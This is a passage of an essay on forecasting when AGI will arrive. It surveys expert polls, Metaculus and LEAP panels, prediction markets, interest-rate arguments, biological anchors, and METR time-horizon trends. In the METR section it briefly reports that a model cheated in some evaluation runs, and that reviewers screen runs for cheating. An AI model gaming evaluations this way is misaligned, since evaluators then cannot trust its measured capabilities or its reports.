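The groups disagreed more about how soon superintelligence would follow HLMI than about when HLMI would arrive. Attendees of the AGI conferences gave a median 15% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI and 90% within thirty years. The most-cited authors gave medians of 5% and 50%.

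The low bar for HLMI lengthens the gap between it and superintelligence. The gap starts when a machine is as good as a typical person at most jobs and ends when one is far better than the best person at most jobs, so it includes the time needed to go from average to world-class. Anyone who defines AGI as matching top experts should expect a shorter gap, even if they agree with these researchers about everything else.

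In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. AI Impacts also asked the researchers about an intelligence explosion, presenting the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, it improves AI, and this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

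| How likely is the argument to be broadly correct? | Share of researchers, 2016 |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Half of the researchers thought the argument was probably wrong, but very few forecasters would ignore a danger or an opportunity that half of a field considers at least about as likely as not. The answers are also more consistent with each other than the answers about dates. Most respondents expected a big acceleration eventually, but many doubted it would happen within five years.

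These answers are ten years old. AI could then do almost none of an AI researcher's work, so respondents had to judge the argument in the abstract. However, 65% already said that progress in their field had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and only 11% said the reverse.

### The AAAI panel

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society for AI researchers, published a panel report on the future of the field. Of the 475 people the panel surveyed, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

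The panel asked about a method, not a date, so this figure doesn't show that AGI is far away, although sceptics cite it as evidence that it is. Like Goertzel, a researcher can think that today's methods will fail and still expect AGI within a few years because someone will invent better ones.

The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. In early 2025, companies had only recently begun to train language models to reason at length before answering. Some respondents would have counted that as a new idea and others as an extension of existing methods, and the two groups could disagree today about whether scaling produced GPT-6 Astra.

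The result matters for forecasts based entirely on growth in computing power. If AGI needs a new idea, its arrival depends on when somebody has that idea, which hardware trends can't predict. That should widen the range of dates in a forecast but not necessarily make them later, since the idea might come next year.

The weight the 76% deserves depends on how well researchers can predict which methods will work, and an old result from Müller and Bostrom isn't encouraging. They asked respondents which approaches on a list might contribute most to HLMI, allowing more than one choice. Cognitive science came first, with 48%. Hand-designed "cognitive architectures" and algorithms copied from the brain each got 42%, neural networks 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. Modern AI consists of neural networks trained on very large datasets with very fast hardware, and none of the three got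 a majority. However, a third of respondents also ticked "methods currently completely unknown", and the survey didn't require anyone to rule methods out.

### Who answers, and what they know

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part in its survey. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which reduces the concern about bias in traits they could look up, such as where people work. But researchers who find AGI interesting may still have been more likely to reply, and they might forecast unusually early dates for it.

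Researchers who publish at conferences also haven't necessarily seen the most advanced systems. Many are academics or students who use the same public models as everybody else. People inside the companies expect much more of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults and found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, against 5% of American workers.

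Anthropic's staff may know something that others don't. They seem to get more out of AI. 59% said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. But people who expect AI to change everything soon are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and the survey can't separate the two effects. The survey also covered the company's whole staff, not only its researchers.

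Even if a survey sampled AI researchers perfectly, their experience building AI might not make them good at forecasting it. Researchers know which techniques work and why recent experiments failed, which helps them guess what models will do next year. But the date of HLMI also depends on how much investors will spend, how fast chip factories can expand, how well robots can handle physical work and what thousands of other researchers will discover. Few people know much about all of these.

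Researchers also get almost no feedback that would improve their forecasts. Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts HLMI in 2047 may retire before anyone can check the prediction. Müller and Bostrom point out that predictions of human-level AI tend to cluster around 25 years away no matter when people make them. The 2023 survey's date for HLMI fits this pattern, at 24 years away, but the 2016 and 2022 surveys' dates, at 45 and 38 years away, don't.

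AI experts' recent forecasts have mostly been too slow where events have tested them. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that experts underestimated progress, though by less than superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments. According to VentureBeat, the researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. AI helped solve one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about three years after the survey.

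A record on mathematics and software is little evidence about the rest of HLMI, so it doesn't justify subtracting a couple of decades from 2047. HLMI includes every physical task, and AI that can prove theorems may still be bad at fitting a kitchen. A better test is to ask the same people repeatedly about things that will happen soon enough to check, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* does with its panel.

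## Forecasting panels and prediction markets

A researcher who takes part in a survey usually answers once, has to guess what the question means and loses nothing by being wrong. Forecasting panels and prediction markets are meant to fix these problems. Their organisers ask the same question repeatedly over months or years, define in advance what would count as a yes, and reward accuracy with a score or money.

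Rewarding forecasters for accuracy works well for events that happen soon. An analysis of about a million resolved questions found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though they were biased in some high-stakes areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). AGI forecasts mostly lack this reward, because nobody can collect a score or a payout until AGI arrives or a deadline passes.

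### Metaculus

Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus and change it later. The site scores people on their accuracy and combines their current forecasts into one, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains. A user called Anthony (2020) wrote its "weak" AGI question, about the date of the first "weakly general" AI system. Later that year, Matthew Barnett (2020) wrote the "strong" question, about the date of the first "general" AI system.

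Both questions require one unified system that can explain what it is doing, and both set four tests:

| Weak AGI | Strong AGI |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won silver in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that has since ended | Pass a two-hour Turing test by text, image and audio, with judges who ask difficult questions |
| Score 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to | Score 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects |
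| Beat three quarters of students on the maths section of the SAT, working from pictures of the pages | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from written instructions |

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median forecast for strong AGI was about 50 years away in 2020, but by February 2026 it was 2033. The latest available median, from some time after mid-May 2026, is November 2030.

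| Date of forecast | Weak AGI, even odds | Strong AGI, even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2051 | about 2070 |
| 2022 | October 2042 | – |
| 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| After mid-May 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The strong median moved about three years later during 2025 and most of the way back in 2026, so the dates have not become steadily earlier, as people often say. Forecasters have become more confident that AGI won't take very long. In October 2025 they gave a 25% chance that it would arrive after June 2045, and in the newest figures they give the same chance that it will arrive after October 2036.

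Small movements probably mean little. In less than three weeks in October 2025, the median for the strong question moved four months earlier, while the median for the weak question moved two months later. The number of people who had answered the strong question also grew from about 1,500 in early 2025 to about 1,900 by mid-2026, so some of the movement may come from newcomers rather than people changing their minds.

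80,000 Hours argues that the strong definition is too hard because it requires a robot, although AI could do remote jobs without one, and too easy because it doesn't test whether a system can work on a long project or have an original scientific idea. Language models are now very good at exams and programming problems, so the remaining uncertainty is probably mostly about the model car and the Turing test.

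The median forecast on the weak question has stayed between one and three years away since 2023. To resolve it, somebody has to run all four tests on one system, including an old video game and a contest that no longer exists, and then persuade Metaculus that the result counts. That is a more likely obstacle than the SAT, since today's models can prove research-level theorems. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) complains that disputes over resolution criteria plague both Metaculus and the prediction markets.

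### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute selects its forecasters rather than accepting anyone who volunteers. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project with monthly surveys. The panel has more than 330 computer scientists, AI industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. About 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

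In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how big AI's impact would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-level scale in which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. The 264 people who answered both times raised their ratings slightly on average, with the superforecasters' average rising from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

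Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast whether and when AGI would arrive. The institute's definition requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it would, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

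These are still the newest LEAP dates for AGI. The next two rounds covered harms (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*) and benefits (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*).

The institute asked for the chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists, so strictly speaking the forecast is about opinion. Unlike the Metaculus question, it doesn't have to wait for someone to have an AI play an old video game, but it adds a delay because more than half the panel must notice AGI and be convinced. If AGI comes in 2050, the forecast also can't be scored in the ordinary way, because a three-year panel will have finished decades earlier.

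Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had proposed something similar in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for questions that events won't settle for a long time. They suggested also scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. This at least gives forecasters feedback, but a panel whose members all share the same mistake could score very well.

Forecasts of opinion are also easy to misread. An early LEAP question asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been rapid, and the institute at first reported the answers as if they were the probability of rapid progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 5% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 10% to see it even if it doesn't. Her answer should be

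$$0.05 \times 80\% + 0.95 \times 10\% = 13.5\%,$$

nearly three times the probability she gives to rapid progress. Readers pointed out the error and the institute corrected its report, as the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* record. The AGI question doesn't have this flaw, because it asks for a probability directly.

### Turning the LEAP date into an overall forecast

It is tempting to report that experts expect AGI by 2050. But 2050 is a conditional date, and the experts gave a 20% chance that its condition wouldn't hold. Multiplying by 0.8 gives the overall chance:

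| By | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

So the experts' answers imply that AGI will more likely than not still be missing in 2050. The overall median lies between 2050 and 2065, and drawing a straight line between those two points puts it at

$$2050 + 15 \times \frac{50 - 40}{60 - 40} = 2057.5,$$

or around 2057. For superforecasters the same multiplication gives 40% by 2047.

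This is only approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the products. In a panel of three, for example, one member might give AGI a 95% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 30% chance of arriving by 2050. The second might answer 80% and 50%, and the third 30% and 90%. The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the members' overall chances for 2050 are 28.5%, 40% and 27%, and their median is 28.5%. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

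### The 2022 tournament

The institute had asked about AGI before, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term dangers from June to October 2022, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The median forecast among 33 superforecasters was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the same strong definition as Metaculus.

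A follow-up survey asked about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The median superforecaster gave it a 3.8% chance by 2070, while the median expert gave it 16%. The superforecasters had also forecast inputs to a well-known model that estimates when transformative AI will arrive from the cost and growth of computing power. With those inputs, the model gives roughly 35% by 2070, far above their direct estimate. They might have thought the model was wrong, which would be a good reason to ignore it, or they might never have compared the two sets of answers.

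Experts and superforecasters also disagreed about economic growth. Superforecasters put the chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% in a year before 2100 at about 3%. AI experts in the tournament put it at 25%, but only five of them answered. In the follow-up survey, 23 AI experts gave a median of 5%.

These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, and 80,000 Hours notes that some of the superforecasters' predictions about computing power have already proved wrong.

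### Why LEAP and Metaculus are decades apart

The Metaculus forecast includes the possibility that AGI never comes, so the fair comparison is with LEAP's overall median of about 2057, not its conditional median of 2050. The gap between the two forecasts is then about 27 years.

Much of the difference must come from the definitions. A system could pass every Metaculus test and still be unable to run a company's accounts for a month. LEAP requires it to beat a very good professional in *every* non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last occupation in which AI reaches that level. The Metaculus definition is harder than LEAP's mainly because it includes a robot test. The superforecasters of 2022 evidently thought a system could pass the Metaculus tests without changing the world very much, since they gave a 25% chance that AI would pass them by 2048 but only a 3.8% chance that AI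 would transform the world by 2070.

Forecasters still disagree when they use the same definition. In 2023 Samotsvety, a group of superforecasters who follow AI closely and whose leaders include Lifland, used the Metaculus definition and gave AGI about a 28% chance by 2030. The superforecasters in the tournament had given it a 25% chance by 2048. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts explains part of the difference, since Samotsvety's own dates had been considerably later in 2022. Selection probably explains some of the rest. People who forecast AI on Metaculus or with Samotsvety tend to have joined because they think AI matters, whereas the institute invited economists and policy researchers who may not think about AGI much.

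LEAP's panelists don't expect AI to stall soon, however. The institute also asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The experts' median forecast was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028.

So the experts expect AI to do a programmer's full day of work by about 2030, but to need another 25 years to beat good professionals at everything else. Lifland expects AI that can code to help close most of that gap within a few years. A panelist who adopted his view could keep the 2030 forecast and still make the AGI forecast twenty years earlier. The panel may already be moving that way, because while the survey was still open, METR published a result for one of Anthropic's models that nearly matched the experts' forecast for the end of the year.

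### Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi and Polymarket are exchanges where people bet real money on events. A "yes" contract pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents suggests a 30% chance. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) says that this year such markets went "from an obscure hobby to a multi-billion dollar industry". Traders who are wrong lose money, and anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by correcting it.

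For AGI, the exchanges need a rule that someone can apply without a philosophical argument. Their contracts have therefore tended to be on whether OpenAI will announce by a certain date that it has achieved AGI, which makes them bets on the company's publicity. Metaculus has run similar questions, including one on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, which resolved "no". These questions can be awkward to resolve. Traders could argue for weeks, for example, about whether Brockman's remarks at the launch of Astra counted as an announcement.

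Even with a perfect definition, long-dated contracts tie up money. Suppose a contract pays out in 2040 and a safe investment earns 4% a year. A "yes" and a "no" together are certain to pay one dollar in 2040, which is worth

$$\frac{1}{1.04^{14}} \approx 0.58$$

dollars today. The exchange still has to collect a full dollar from the two buyers to guarantee the payout. For both of them to think they have a good deal, their probabilities have to add up to at least 1.73. That could happen if one were 90% sure that AGI would arrive by 2040 and the other 85% sure that it wouldn't. Anyone less certain does better by leaving the money in the bank, so the price would come from a few people with extreme views. An exchange can solve this by paying interest on open bets, as Kalshi has done.

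Interest doesn't help with the other difficulty, which is that a dollar may not be worth the same after AGI. If everyone is dead, a winning bet is worthless, and if everyone is rich, it is worth very little. Let $p$ be a trader's probability of AGI and $m$ the value to her of a dollar after AGI, compared with a dollar otherwise. The most she should pay for a "yes" contract, leaving interest aside, is

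$$q = \frac{pm}{pm + 1 - p}.$$

A trader who thinks AGI has a 50% chance, and that money will be worth a fifth as much afterwards, should pay no more than 17 cents for a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives. Another trader might also think the chance is 50% but fear that AGI will take her job, which would make each dollar worth three times as much to her. She should pay up to 75 cents, because the contract insures her against that loss. A price of 17 or 75 cents could therefore come from traders who all think AGI has a 50% chance.

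### What interest rates say about AGI

Bond markets are far larger than prediction markets, and some bonds run for thirty years or more. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high if investors expected transformative AI within that time.

If AI is about to make people much richer, they have less reason to save, because they will have plenty later. If AI is about to kill them, they have no reason to save at all. In both cases people try to save less and borrow more, and interest rates rise until borrowing matches saving. A standard equation in economics expresses this as

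$$r = \rho + h + \theta g,$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is people's impatience, $h$ is the yearly chance of extinction, $g$ is the growth of consumption and $\theta$ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With $\rho$ at 1%, $\theta$ at 1, growth of 2% and no danger, the rate is 3%. If people expected the economy to grow by 30% a year, it would be 31%.

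When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote, long-term real interest rates in the United States were below 2%. They concluded that either transformative AI was not close or the bond market was badly wrong. If the market was wrong, anyone who knew better could make money by betting that rates would rise. The argument is appealing because it works equally well for utopia and extinction, so it avoids the problem of worthless payouts. Someone who expects to die in 2035 can benefit today by borrowing for thirty years and spending the money.

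The weakest point is the assumption about growth. AI could do most office work without making the economy grow by 30% a year. In its summer 2026 round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how fast advanced economies would grow in 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 were rapid. The median expert said 5%, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and gave only a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. In the equation, growth of 5% gives an interest rate of 6%. If investors thought that outcome had a 25% chance, and otherwise expected 2% growth, the rate would rise by about 0.75 percentage points. Government borrowing can easily move rates by that much, so nobody could tell from a bond yield how likely investors thought AGI was.

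AI could also push interest rates down for a while, because workers who fear for their jobs may save more even if the economy is about to boom. The growth that affects rates comes from deploying AI, which may lag its capabilities by years, so low rates are better evidence against explosive economic growth in the 2030s than against AGI in the 2030s.

Other critics doubt that bond traders have thought about AGI. Betting against long-term bonds pays off only when other investors change their minds, and a fund manager who makes the bet ten years too early will probably lose her clients before that happens. The claim that markets already reflect everything people know also looks weaker than it did in 2023. Alexander met the founder of a forecasting start-up whose AI was reportedly beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed the report but conceded that the result might be luck. If a program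 can do that with public information, market prices did not fully reflect that information.

Investors in AI companies are making a different bet from bondholders. Sarma and colleagues count investors' spending among the informative inputs, because investors are risking their own money. But a data centre can pay for itself by running coding assistants and chatbots, so investors can fund one without an opinion on whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2057.

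## Forecasts built from computing power and measured trends

A modeller starts from a measurable quantity, such as the price of computing power or the length of the tasks AI can do, projects it forward, and finds the year in which it crosses a threshold. Members of a forecasting panel can arrive at a date however they like, but a modeller has to show each step, so anyone who disagrees can change the numbers they object to. The modeller still has to choose the threshold and the shape of the curve, and those choices often matter more than the measurements.

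### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra published the best-known early model in 2020, when she was a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She used it to estimate when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, with the human brain as a guide to how much computation the training would take. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament supplied inputs to the same model.

She took the brain to perform roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second, give or take a factor of a hundred. A person lives for about $10^9$ seconds by the age of 30 or so, which gives

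$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24}$$

operations. If training an AI is like raising a child, that might be enough. GPT-3, which came out the same year, had already used about a third of it. But a child starts with a brain that evolution designed. If training has to repeat evolution's work as well, the bill includes everything that every animal's nervous system has ever computed, which Cotra put at about $10^{41}$ operations.

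She gave both extremes little weight. Most of it went to three estimates in between, which assume a neural network on the scale of the brain and work out its training as

$$C = F \times H \times N.$$

Here $F$ is the number of operations the network performs per second of experience, $N$ is the number of training examples it needs, and $H$ is the number of seconds of experience before it gets feedback on an example. A network predicting the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one learning to run a company might wait years. Cotra's three estimates use a short, a medium and a long $H$, and each step up multiplies the computation by about a thousand.

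Next she projected the largest training run that developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and that better methods would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of GDP. Under these assumptions, the largest affordable run would grow tenfold in a little under three years. For each year, she added up the weights of the estimates that such a run would satisfy, and the total passed 50% in about 2050.

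In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040. She had lowered her threshold to AI that could automate AI research, and she had come to think that training with quick feedback might be enough to produce it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that the number of operations a brain needs is a poor guide to the number a computer needs, because the two use their operations so differently. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison between brains and computers in 1988 and expected human-level machines by about 2010.

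I think the bigger problem is the weights, because Cotra had to decide by judgement how much to trust each brain estimate. A tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by only about three years, but the estimates range over seventeen powers of ten, which moves it by nearly half a century. The growth rates also matter a lot. If better methods halved the computation needed every year, the affordable run would grow tenfold in under two years instead of three.

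Cotra now works at METR, and her recent forecasts are about software tasks rather than comparisons with the brain. In January 2026 she guessed that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at tasks that take a software engineer 24 hours. By March, a new model had already reached about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her software forecasts felt "much too conservative". She didn't give a new date for AGI.

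### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure she was using in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the AI completes successfully half the time. It measures task difficulty, though people often take it to mean how long an AI can work without supervision. The AI is usually several times faster than the human on tasks it completes, and METR does not count the AI's time toward the horizon.

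METR built its current set of 228 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a program can grade. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow person doesn't distort much. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that tasks usually get about four attempts, but that METR had no valid human time for 29% of them and used an expert's estimate instead.

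METR then runs each AI six times on every task, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. For each AI, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success $p$ to the task's length $t$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t.$$

A more capable AI has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ measures how fast its success rate falls each time the task gets twice as long. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. At 80% the left side is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, and the horizon shrinks to

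$$t_{80} = t_{50} \times 2^{-1.39/\beta}.$$

In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to a LessWrong user's post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two numbers imply a $\beta$ of about 0.56. The same curve gives GPT-5 about a one-in-four chance on an eight-hour task and a 99% horizon of half a minute. That last estimate is unreliable, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. Still, 80% is well below the reliability most employers expect.

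A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, and its chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend and the latest values

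The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which moved to the current set of tasks. The fifth comes from Cotra. The last comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays The Information's account of a newer and harder set of tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
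| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | – |

METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 2.3 hours with the old tasks to 3.6 with the new ones. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every 196 days, or about seven months. Counting only models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. Counting only models since 2024, it was 109 days with the old tasks and 89 with the new ones.

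*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on that release, put the recent pace at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that the pace would drop again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with automatic feedback) took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. Tenfold a year is one doubling every 3.6 months, the same doubling time that Faisal reports for November 2026, so the slowdown had not come by then.

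The newest values are also the least reliable. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Only five tasks in the set take 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated in some runs. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it dropped those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not endorse any of these figures.

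METR addressed the shortage of long tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The trend could still be biased if METR's strongest engineers took the hardest tasks, because the long tasks would then be longer than they appear from the recorded times. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

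### From three hours to a month

As of May 2026, the top 80% horizon on METR's chart was 3.1 hours. A working month is about 167 hours. To get from one to the other, the horizon has to double

$$\log_2\frac{167}{3.1} \approx 5.75$$

times. At four months a doubling that takes 23 months and ends in about April 2028. At seven months it takes just over 40 and ends in September 2029. A mistake in the starting point does less damage than a mistake in the rate: if the true horizon in May was 2.3 times shorter than METR thought, the first date slips by only about five months.

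The choice of success rate matters about as much. If GPT-6 Astra really had a 50% horizon of 40 hours at its release in September 2026, it was two doublings short of a month. At the recent pace, some model would reach a one-month horizon at 50% in spring 2027, a year before the earlier of the two dates for 80%.

For the trend to continue, companies have to keep increasing the computing power and effort that go into training. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expected growth in both training compute and human labour to slow. Developers also have to find ways of training AI on month-long tasks, for which feedback comes slowly, and a doubling of task length has to mean roughly the same thing at 100 hours as at one hour.

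Nguyen and Fithian found that this last condition had already failed in one part of the scale. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. This mildly supports extending the line, though their data contain very few long tasks. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

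*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, raises a more general form of this worry. Every measure of AI ability could stretch some parts of the scale and squash others, so a curve that bends upwards on one measure might be straight on another. I find this convincing as an objection to claims that AI itself is "improving exponentially". It is a weaker objection to a forecast that AI will do month-long software tasks by 2028, because that forecast is about the measure itself.

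### Why a one-month horizon need not be AGI

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't let AI automate all jobs, and they also apply to a one-month horizon. The people it times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, so someone who knows the project would finish much sooner. The tasks come from a few technical fields. They also have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, which most jobs don't. When METR had people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests, AI did substantially worse.

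Time horizons have grown exponentially in other fields too, but from different starting points. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If the time horizon for some kind of work is a thousandth of that for software, it is about ten doublings behind. That is a lag of more than three years if time horizons double every four months, or nearly six years if they double every seven.

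METR's November tests included work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and so train on them easily. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up. Forecasters are therefore extending a trend from the field where AI has improved fastest.

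OpenAI and Google recently released data on how AI performs on their own staff's work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared these data with METR's time horizons. He calculated that an extrapolation of METR's horizons gave 26.7 hours at 80% success by September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

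Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation, which Naam based on a general index of AI ability. Doubling METR's measured 3.1 hours every four months gives only about 6 hours by September, which is 30 times OpenAI's figure. The 80% threshold also sharply shortens the measured horizon when work is messy. If a fifth of the tasks staff give an AI are impossible as described, no AI can have an 80% horizon of any length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he has heard. Even so, a factor of 30 is almost five doublings, and he finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied.

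Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing the chart as though it showed that AI is about to replace office workers. The chart can't show that on its own, but it can support a forecast about coding, and the AI Futures Project has used it to make one.

### How AI 2027 turned the trend into a date

The scenario *AI 2027* came with a model, published in April 2025, that forecast when AI would become a superhuman coder, meaning one better than a company's best engineers and fast and cheap enough to run in large numbers. The model used two methods. One extended METR's trend line until the time horizon was long enough for such a coder. The other started from the date when AI would match top humans on a set of AI research problems, then added time for each remaining gap in ability, such as working on huge codebases or without quick feedback. Both methods allowed for AI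 speeding up the research along the way. Running the model many times with different inputs gave a range of dates.

The authors thought the horizon might grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. One reasonable argument for this is that someone who can do a two-year project can probably do a four-year one, because it needs few new skills, whereas going from one minute to two might need several. Also, an AI with every human skill would have no limit to its horizon relative to humans, and plain exponential growth never reaches an unlimited horizon.

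But a superexponential curve can do strange things to a forecast. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. All the doublings together, however many there are, take

$$4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + \dots = \frac{4}{1-0.9} = 40$$

months. The horizon becomes infinite in September 2029. The table starts both curves from 3.1 hours in May 2026.

| 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling is 10% quicker |
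|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.75 | April 2028 | November 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | June 2028 |
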